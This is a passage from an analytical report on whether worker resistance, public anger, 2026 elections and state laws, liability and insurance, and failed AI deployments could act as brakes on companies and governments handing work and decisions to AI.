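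Writers have less control over their replacement, and would lose leverage if AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much as their own. Their contract also expired on 1 May 2026, so the union had to bargain again when AI was much more capable than it had been in 2023. Any contract with an end date can hold a technology back for years, but its renewal depends on how much leverage workers still have when it expires.

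### When nobody revolts

Most automation has caused no revolt. Telephone companies, for example, once employed many women to connect calls by hand, then replaced them with automatic switching over several decades. Caprettini and Voth contrast cases like this with the Swing riots. Threshing had been the main winter work for labourers, the largest occupational group in most English counties, and machines quickly destroyed much of it. Telephone operators, by contrast, were a small part of the workforce. Other recent technologies have also often created skilled jobs, whereas the threshing machine mostly replaced men with horses, women and boys.

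Whether AI provokes a strong response may therefore depend on how quickly and widely it displaces people. A sudden collapse in office work could produce resistance like that of 1830 on a much larger scale. If companies instead replace one occupation at a time, each group may be too small to resist effectively, and those who still have work may see little reason to join in. Davidson expects the slow pace of gradual disempowerment to give people time to respond, but slow change has provoked the least resistance in the past.

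Delay helped the farm labourers because other work was easier to find by the time the machines returned. If AI could do that other work too, a ten-year delay would not help by itself. People would have to use the time to secure something that would last even if their labour were no longer needed.

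## Whether public anger and visible harm now lead to binding limits

The English machine-breakers had to frighten farmers and mill owners because hardly any of them could vote. Most people who dislike AI today can, so their anger has a legal route to the same end:

harm → (+) concern → (+) political priority → (+) binding rules → (−) delegation

In the United States in 2026, concern is widespread and has begun to change the law. But few of the new rules limit what companies and governments may hand over to AI.

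### Worry without a clear target

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 US adults polled in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China, President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

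Some of this concern comes before any harm. A Minnesota truck driver told the two reporters that he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. Such worry could start the balancing effect sooner than the simple backlash loop does, because that loop only starts once people have been hurt.

But vague worry is hard to turn into law. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns in 2026. Mamo said voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, but weren't angry about anything specific that AI had done. Asked what politicians could offer worried workers, he said he didn't think anyone had a robust answer yet. Rules on AI-related layoffs, for example, would need a way to tell which job losses AI had caused.

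Worried voters also have no obvious party to turn to. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Forty-one local votes

In the November 2026 midterms, voters decided directly on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, in 41 local contests. Opponents of building them won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Edgewater, Florida, banned data centres in its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large operators seeking tax breaks, according to a Semafor report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*.

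Such measures tend to reach the ballot where people already object, so these places weren't a random sample. But Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

Data centres gave people's anger a target. Residents blamed them for higher electricity bills and worried about their water supply, and a proposed building has an address and needs planning permission. This completes a balancing loop:

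delegation → (+) demand for data centres → (+) local costs → (+) votes against building → (−) computing supply → (+) delegation

The link from votes to computing supply is uncertain, because developers may build elsewhere.

A local ballot also turns anger into law more directly, because a Republican who objects to a data centre can vote against it without voting for a Democrat. In elections for office, party loyalty gets in the way. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

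### How much AI mattered to voters

AI's effect on the elections to Congress is harder to judge, because the poll figures range from 1% to 56%. Mills describes a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal in which AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from October in which 3% called AI data centres the country's most important issue. But in NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

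These figures don't necessarily conflict, because someone can name only one issue as the most important but can call several issues major factors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that even more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. AI therefore seems to be an issue that many voters care about but few put first.

Public anger and visible harm may be enough to pass laws that cost little. Limits on delegation to AI would be expensive for employers, who would fight them, so legislators might pass them only if they believed their own seats depended on the issue.

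Reason argues that the 3% figure understates the importance of data centres, because anger about them adds to anger about prices, which were voters' main concern. This is plausible, but people who are mainly angry about their electricity bills might be satisfied with lower ones. Republicans in Congress tried to offer them that with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which failed. It would have spared households and small businesses the cost of the grid upgrades that data centres need, but it would not have limited what companies do with AI.

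Newsweek goes further and suggests that politicians lost their seats because they supported AI. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as having lost, 13 had "AI booster" scores on its scorecard. That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, though this could be because many of their opponents had turned against data centres too.

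### What the campaign money bought

In 2026, groups that favour stricter AI rules spent more on elections than the industry's side did, although the lobbying branch of the feedback loop predicts that AI profits will pay for weaker rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million. The groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million.

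| Group | Main supporters | Aim | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost all three of its competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding rules for companies that build the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
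| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI money a political liability | All of their targets lost |

Gage warns that these results are hard to separate from the Democrats' gain of more than 40 House seats. Party seems to have mattered more than AI money. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have a combined record of 11 wins out of 11, but that counts the defeat of Ohio senator Jon Husted twice, and nine of the ten people they opposed were Republicans. In one Florida district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First.

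The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million to help him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The industry's losses could still make legislators more willing to regulate, if they now fear it less. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that cryptocurrency groups got much of their influence from legislators' fear of them, and that they kept their success rates high by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. But it has more than $20 million left and intends to compete again in 2028.

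Public First's funding is also harder to interpret because Anthropic, an AI company, gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm. Strict rules for the most advanced models might prevent a catastrophe without reducing the number of jobs AI takes over.

### What the new state laws require

Three states have passed broad laws on the most advanced AI models, known as frontier AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who report dangers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

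New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set the maximum at $10 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down after technology companies lobbied against the bill.

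Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), with audits every year from 2028. Audits are stronger than disclosure alone because outside auditors can find problems that a company would prefer not to publish.

A developer could obey all three laws while its customers replaced their entire workforces. Disclosure might still speed up a later response, as the AI Safety Camp team argued, but someone would have to pass a law limiting delegation.

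A few narrow laws limit how AI can be used. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Since January 2025, California has let health insurers refuse to pay for care as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or other qualified professional makes the decision.

| Rule | Main type | Direct effect on delegation |
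|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and audits | None |
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Protection of children and people at risk of suicide | Little, because the chatbots remain legal |
| Local data-centre measures | Limits on building | None, though they may reduce computing supply |
| Illinois law on AI therapy | Limit on delegation | Bans one use of AI |
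| California law on insurance decisions | Limit on delegation | Keeps a professional in charge of one kind of decision |

Both limits on delegation are in healthcare, where the law already restricts who may do the work and organised professions have a reason to defend it. A broader attempt failed in October 2025, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

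Requiring a human decision may also achieve little if the person barely reviews each case, because software then in effect makes the decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

### Whether Washington will override the states

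State AI laws bind only as long as the federal government lets them stand. A 2025 budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. But in December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state ones.

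An executive order can't repeal a state law, and under this one the advisers had to leave certain state rules alone, including those that protect children and most rules on data-centre infrastructure. The order did not exempt limits on how private companies use AI to replace people, which are the rules that would do most to slow delegation.

The midterms make a sweeping federal override of state AI laws less likely. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong frontier AI law in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He thinks this law will be tougher than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and will override less state law. He thinks even a pause on building data centres is possible.

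Any such law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to overturn his veto. On Hashim's early count, the Democrats could have up to 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to overturn a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because AI is becoming more important to voters and the industry is softening its opposition, but he says nothing about Trump is certain.

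Congress can investigate without the president's signature. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects AI and data centres to feature prominently in investigations, with subpoenas likely early in 2027 but hard to enforce. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) sort lawmakers' announced plans into ten categories. These include data centres, chips, surveillance and Elon Musk's companies, but none is specifically about jobs or automation. Hearings could uncover harms and lead to new laws, but under these plans they would mostly concern corruption, prices and the power of particular companies.

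Requiring approval for new models could slow delegation somewhat by delaying their release. But a law like the one Hashim expects would probably not stop employers from using approved models in place of staff.

### What a disaster can do

Disasters have produced much stricter laws than these. From 1957, doctors in dozens of countries prescribed thalidomide as a sedative and for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety.

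Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices. Opponents had already weakened his bill when *The Washington Post* published Kelsey's story in July 1962. President Kennedy signed a stronger bill less than three months later. It required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to get FDA approval before selling it. Under the old law, they could sell a drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. The requirement to prove effectiveness also applied to drugs approved since 1938, and the FDA eventually judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

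This was possible because the harm was visible and had a single known cause, an agency was ready to enforce new rules, and Kefauver had already drafted a bill. The disaster turned a low priority into an urgent one. It happened mainly outside the United States, so a catastrophe involving AI in one country might similarly lead to laws in another.

A gradual loss of human influence may never produce an event that provokes public anger, because it has no specific date and leaves no obvious product to ban. A fatal AI error or a sudden wave of layoffs would attract attention, but the resulting law would probably address only that error or those layoffs, not the gradual loss of influence.

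A strict safety law could also increase delegation to AI. The 1962 law forced companies to test their drugs properly, but people didn't take less medicine as a result. If anything, the tests gave patients and doctors more reason to trust the drugs that passed. Government approval could likewise make hospitals, banks and courts more willing to use AI.

Slow harms sometimes lead to binding rules without a disaster. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, but California did not ban smoking in most enclosed workplaces until 1995, 31 years later. In the worked model, a response that always lags by ten years or more cannot bring delegation under control if it would otherwise grow by about 11% a year, however strong the response is.

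### Rules that loosen as AI improves

Legislators and regulators can also remove limits on delegation. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot, begun in October 2026, that allows an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews each decision afterwards until the 500th patient. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

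The pilot creates a reinforcing loop, provided that the AI performs well:

delegation → (+) record of safe use → (−) human review → (−) delegation

This is a sensible way to introduce a low-risk treatment, and it may help patients who struggle to see a doctor. But 500 patients are too few to rule out rare problems. Even if none of them suffered a serious error, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 167 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range, estimated by dividing 3 by the number of cases). That rate might be acceptable for acne cream but not for heart medication.

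The Utah rules restrict AI only until it is shown to be reliable, so they weaken as AI improves, just as companies' fear of costly mistakes does. A state that wanted to preserve people's influence would need to write that goal into law and accept that some decisions might be slower, more expensive or even worse as a result. None of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois does this.

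### How to tell whether the brake binds

The best evidence would come from a rule that keeps people in charge of work AI could do more cheaply. Suppose one state starts requiring a person to decide every disability benefit claim and a similar state doesn't. Before the rule takes effect, AI alone decides 20% of claims in both states. If three years later AI alone decides 5% in the first state and 60% in the second, the rule has probably lowered AI's share by about 55 percentage points. If the figures are 55% and 60%, the rule has done little.

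Researchers would also have to check how long officials spend on each claim and how often they reject the AI's recommendation. Otherwise, a state where officials approve every recommendation in a second or two would look like a success. Illinois's ban on AI therapy already allows a rough comparison of this kind between states, since many others have no such law.

One effective rule would not establish a balancing loop, because it might be an isolated case. Researchers would need to find that the places and industries where AI takes over the most work later adopt stricter limits, and that these limits survive lobbying and federal challenges. If people hand more work and decisions to AI for several years while legislators pass only disclosure rules, protections for children and measures to make electricity cheaper, then public anger is changing the law without slowing that transfer.

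## Whether liability and insurance slow the use of autonomous AI

Courts can make delegation more expensive even where legislators have passed no law on AI. If a company's AI system injures a customer, the company may have to pay damages, and claims like this push up the price of insurance:

delegation → (+) harm to other people → (+) damages and premiums → (−) delegation

In the loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, mistakes cost a company money. Liability also makes it pay for harm to other people, which it might otherwise ignore.

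### When a company keeps a person in charge

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that running one unsupervised is worthwhile for a company only if the benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of safeguards and any remaining risk. They observe that organisations often have a person approve the agent's work instead, so that someone is accountable for an expensive mistake.

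Suppose a property company uses AI to decide 100,000 repair requests a year and pays five employees $100,000 each to check the decisions. Without these checks, one decision in 1,000 would lead to harm, such as a gas leak that nobody fixed, and the company would pay an average of $8,000 in damages per case, or $800,000 a year. The employees catch three-quarters of these mistakes, which cuts the damages to $200,000. Dismissing them would save $500,000 in pay but add $600,000 in damages, so the company keeps them.

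| Situation (invented numbers) | Pay saved by dismissing the employees | Added cost of claims or insurance | Does the company keep them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $500,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
| AI makes half as many mistakes | $500,000 | $300,000 | No |
| AI makes half as many mistakes, but an insurer charges twice the expected damages | $500,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
| AI makes the original number of mistakes, but only a third of injured tenants can prove their case | $500,000 | $200,000 | No |

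The company has a financial reason to keep the employees only while AI would make more than about one harmful mistake in 1,200 decisions. Insurers who can't estimate a risk tend to charge more for it, which may keep people in charge for a while after AI has become reliable enough to replace them. But if tenants struggle to prove their cases, the company can dismiss the employees even if the AI hasn't improved.

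### Harms that liability misses

Proving a case against an AI system can be hard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose lead author works for an AI insurer, explains that the fault may lie in the underlying model or in what another company built on top of it. A web page that misled an agent may have changed by the time anyone investigates. Few claims will be large enough to justify a full technical investigation, and companies sometimes hide what they find because it could be evidence of negligence.

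Some companies also couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose a company worth $10 million has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. Its incentive to be careful is a hundredth of what it would be if it could pay in full.

Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often use contracts to refuse responsibility for the wider losses their systems cause. The risk of having to pay for these losses may still discourage a company from delegating to AI, but much less if it can pass them on to customers who never agreed to the risk or didn't understand it.

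Liability offers the least protection against disempowerment itself. A worker whom a company replaces with a competent AI system usually has no claim if the company follows employment law. Citizens cannot sue their government for no longer needing their taxes. Courts compensate particular people for particular wrongs, but people could lose their influence even if every company obeyed the law and every AI system worked as intended.

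Careless companies may also pay less for the same harm as people lose work, because damages for death or a disabling injury usually include lost earnings. For a 35-year-old who earns $60,000 a year and expects to work for another 30 years, lost earnings could be up to $1.8 million before adjustments. If AI had already taken over this person's job and they had no prospect of another, this part of the damages could be close to zero.

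### What the courts have decided

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, treats the case as one in which AI created a legal liability without any human decision.

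The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it makes it harder for companies to blame their chatbots. However, the sum the company had to pay was small. If a chatbot replaced one employee who cost C$50,000 a year, the company would have to lose more than 60 such cases a year before the payouts exceeded the savings.

In August 2025, a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend. The jury gave McGee 67% of the blame and Tesla 33%. The law firm WSHB describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot.

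A judge upheld the verdict against Tesla in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber filed a brief asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, and a trade association for insurers joined it. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems failed in March, though legislators can introduce it again.

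If the verdict stands, carmakers will have to take more care with systems that rely on a driver's attention. This might not reduce automation, because a company could respond by developing a car that doesn't need a driver instead of monitoring drivers more closely.

State governments can sue too, including where individual victims couldn't afford to. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, especially for children. They also allege that it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. If the states win, ChatGPT may become safer, but employers could still use it to replace staff.

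### What changes in the EU

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the directive extends strict liability to software, including AI. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

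The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims, partly because people can also recover damages for psychological harm. The directive closes one of the gaps described above because, as Reed Smith points out, companies can't use contracts to escape liability to the people they injure. But Pinsent Masons notes that the old rules still apply to products that companies put on the market before the deadline.

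The directive has little bearing on most office automation. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and it mainly applies to companies that make products. If an employer uses another company's AI to reject job applicants unfairly, the directive is unlikely to help the applicants, because it doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence by companies that make or use AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Taylor Wessing argues that the withdrawal makes the Product Liability Directive's coverage of AI even more important. But for most decisions that employers, banks and landlords hand to AI, people in the EU still have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

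### Why insurers are pulling back

Until recently, ordinary business insurance often covered harm from AI because nothing in the policy excluded it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and explains that it makes insurers uneasy because one mistake could lead to thousands of claims. For example, a faulty AI inspection system could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed.

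In January 2026, the data company Verisk introduced three standard exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
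- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under policies for finished products and completed work.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further. Its exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals applies to almost any use of AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and that regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. Insurers that have permission may not use the exclusions, though, and in July 2026 a Verisk vice-president who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers had adopted them.

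Insurers are especially worried about many customers making claims at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If their risks are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims and will very rarely get more than 20. If they all use the same AI model, and it has a 1% chance of failing at every company that year, the insurer will usually get no claims but will occasionally get 1,000. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of business deployments, so this is a realistic concern.

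Other insurers see an opportunity. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that insurers are specialising. Munich Re, for example, emphasises models whose performance gets worse over time, while Armilla emphasises AI that makes things up. The paper relies mostly on insurers' public statements, and the contracts may be less generous. Trout and colleagues put the highest coverage limits at $50 million, far below what the largest companies would need.

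### Whether missing cover has stopped anyone

There is little evidence that a lack of insurance has delayed AI projects. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI projects because of possible errors and malfunctions. In another survey, over 90% of respondents wanted insurance designed for generative AI. Neither figure shows how many projects companies delayed or cancelled because they couldn't get cover. Fear of errors could slow a project even with full insurance, since a payout doesn't restore a company's reputation.

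AI adoption has kept rising. Risk & Insurance's *Most Companies See AI Benefits, But ROI Timeline Stretches Into 2028* (2026) reports that 63% of organisations in a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher used AI in at least part of their business, up from 45% in 2025. The results came out only weeks after Verisk's exclusions took effect, so they can't show whether the exclusions slowed adoption.

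Many companies may not have reacted because they don't know they've lost cover. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports this view from Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk. If she is right, some companies will find out only when they make a claim. Until then, they will keep delegating to AI as if they were insured, which delays the loop.

Lawsuits have so far put little pressure on companies that merely use AI. Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025, but patents and copyright were the two largest categories that Insurance Journal listed. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that use AI barely appear. Liability may do the least to slow the employers who decide whether to replace people with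 AI.

According to an estimate in Trout and colleagues' report, the insurance gap could cost the United States about $200 billion in lost output over a decade if there is no disaster. That is about a tenth of the gain from AI projected in the same calculation. The estimate comes from the lead author's employer, which sells AI insurance and so has a reason to stress the problem, yet even this figure suggests that the gap is a fairly weak brake on AI use.

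A disaster could make insurance slow the use of autonomous AI much more. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted major construction projects and grounded airlines. Governments then restored cover. Similarly, US electricity companies wouldn't build nuclear power stations until Congress limited their liability in 1957. So insurers can stop an industry within weeks, but a government that wants the industry to continue can take over the risk.

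Trout and colleagues want governments to prepare such support for AI before a disaster. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes policies to make insurance speed up adoption. These measures could compensate more victims, but they would remove some of the pressure to keep people in charge.

### When insurance favours automation

This argument depends on AI causing more claims than the people it replaces, but driverless taxis seem to cause fewer. Waymo (2024) describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with what human drivers would have caused. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. They also had far fewer claims than recent human-driven cars with modern safety features, so newer vehicles don't fully explain the result.

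There were two injury claims, against about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Chance could have kept the number down, but even if the true average were seven, the reduction would be over 70%. A later Waymo study, which counted crashes instead of claims over 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo took part in both studies and operates in a limited number of cities, so the figures might not hold for other companies or on icy roads.

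Where AI is safer, the loop changes:

delegation → (−) harm to other people → (+) damages and premiums → (−) delegation

This loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. If insuring a taxi with a human driver cost $10,000 a year (another invented number) and driverless taxis had 90% fewer claims, the owner might save $9,000 a year on insurance, in addition to the driver's wages.

Negligence law could have the same effect. Courts often decide whether someone was careless by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. If an AI system detected tumours more reliably than doctors and cost little to use, a hospital that left the decision to a doctor might be negligent.

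It isn't clear how many other jobs resemble driving. Trout and colleagues found that AI use was growing faster than reported incidents, which suggests fewer incidents per use. But they had only three years of data and counted near misses along with actual harm. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Premiums depend on the frequency and size of claims, so insurance could favour automation in some industries and people in others.

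### A person kept on to take the blame

Liability may keep a person in the job without keeping that person in control. Tesla said in a 2016 video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla had staged the footage. The Florida crash showed that the driver was in fact essential. McGee took most of the blame for that crash, which he could have prevented only by paying attention while the car mostly drove itself.

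An office can have the same problem. Suppose the property company keeps one of its five employees to approve all 100,000 repair requests. Working 1,800 hours a year, the employee has about 65 seconds for each request, compared with nearly five and a half minutes when five people shared the work. The employee is accountable for every mistake but has little chance of finding them. If courts accept the employee's signature as proof of care, the company saves $400,000 a year and keeps much of its legal protection.

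Insurers could make such reviews more meaningful, because they pay when a reviewer misses something. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use records from AI providers to check whether human approval happens as planned. Xu and colleagues propose that people step in only when the loss they could prevent is greater than the cost of their time. Reviewers might then examine a few difficult cases properly, but software would choose the cases, and the company would need fewer reviewers. In both schemes, the insurer aims to reduce claims, so it has no reason to pay for human judgement that doesn't reduce them.

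Requiring a person's signature can give people more influence if the requirement is set by law. If only a person may approve an eviction or a prison sentence, the people who do this work can refuse together and nobody can lawfully replace them with AI, which would give them some of the leverage that dockworkers have. A requirement that comes only from an insurer will probably last until the insurer decides that AI is safer without human approval.

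## How often AI failures bring human workers back

A company can regret replacing its staff without anyone suing it. If its AI does the work badly, customers complain, faults get through, and the company has its own reason to hire people again:

delegation → (+) poor work → (+) rehiring → (−) delegation

Bussewitz (2026) reports for the Associated Press that employers ask workers back after AI layoffs often enough for this to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang", but that it is hard to know how common the practice is.

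The nickname covers four outcomes. A company may return all the work to people, which is the only outcome that leaves both the work and the workers where they were before. It may return some of the work and leave the rest to AI. It may drop one system and wait for a better one. Or it may hire people again for less money, on looser terms or in another country.

### Six well-known reversals

| Case | What the company did | Outcome |
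|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2018 | Removed some of the robots that were slowing production of its Model 3 car | Partial return |
| Cruise, 2023–24 | Took its robotaxis off the road after an accident, and never restored the service | Withdrawal, while its competitor Waymo kept growing |
| McDonald's, 2024 | Ended a trial of AI order-taking at more than 100 drive-throughs | Pause before another system |
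| Klarna, 2025 | Recruited human customer service agents again | Partial return, on looser terms |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2025 | Cancelled 45 job cuts | Full return |
| Ford, 2026 | Disclosed that it had added about 350 experienced engineers | Partial return, with AI still in use |

Commonwealth Bank is the only one of these employers that fully reversed its cuts. In July 2025 it announced that a new AI "voice bot" had made 45 customer service jobs unnecessary. Human Resources Director's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports that in August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave. According to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*, the bank said AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, while the union said calls were rising. Even the bank's figure looks too small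 to justify the cuts. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week amount to about nine full-time jobs. Calls would have to average more than 50 minutes to account for all 45.

But the bot's shortcomings alone may not have saved the jobs. The union had taken the bank to the workplace tribunal, and Information Age reports that the union credited the reversal to weeks of pressure from staff. Without a union, the bank might have cut the jobs and let customers wait longer.

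Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most famous case but a much weaker example of people returning. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in a month, about two-thirds of the total and equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

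The chatbot kept most of the work, though, and took on more while Klarna hired some people. CX Dive reported at the time of the supposed reversal that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. In November 2026 a spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna had directly hired a "small number" of skilled people for complex and sensitive cases (Joshua Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*). The new agents were also meant to replace a few thousand people who already worked for Klarna through contractors. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes the new hires logging in from home in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber-type of setup".

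Ford hired, promoted or brought back about 350 engineers over three years, many of them former employees, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Some headlines gave the false impression that Ford had replaced all 350 with AI and then rehired them. Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had wrongly believed that AI would be enough if it was given the design requirements. The engineers look for likely failures before a part reaches the factory, and Ford's chief executive puts the savings in warranty and recall costs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Ford still credits AI with some of the improvement, so it seems to have found that it needed both the engineers and AI.

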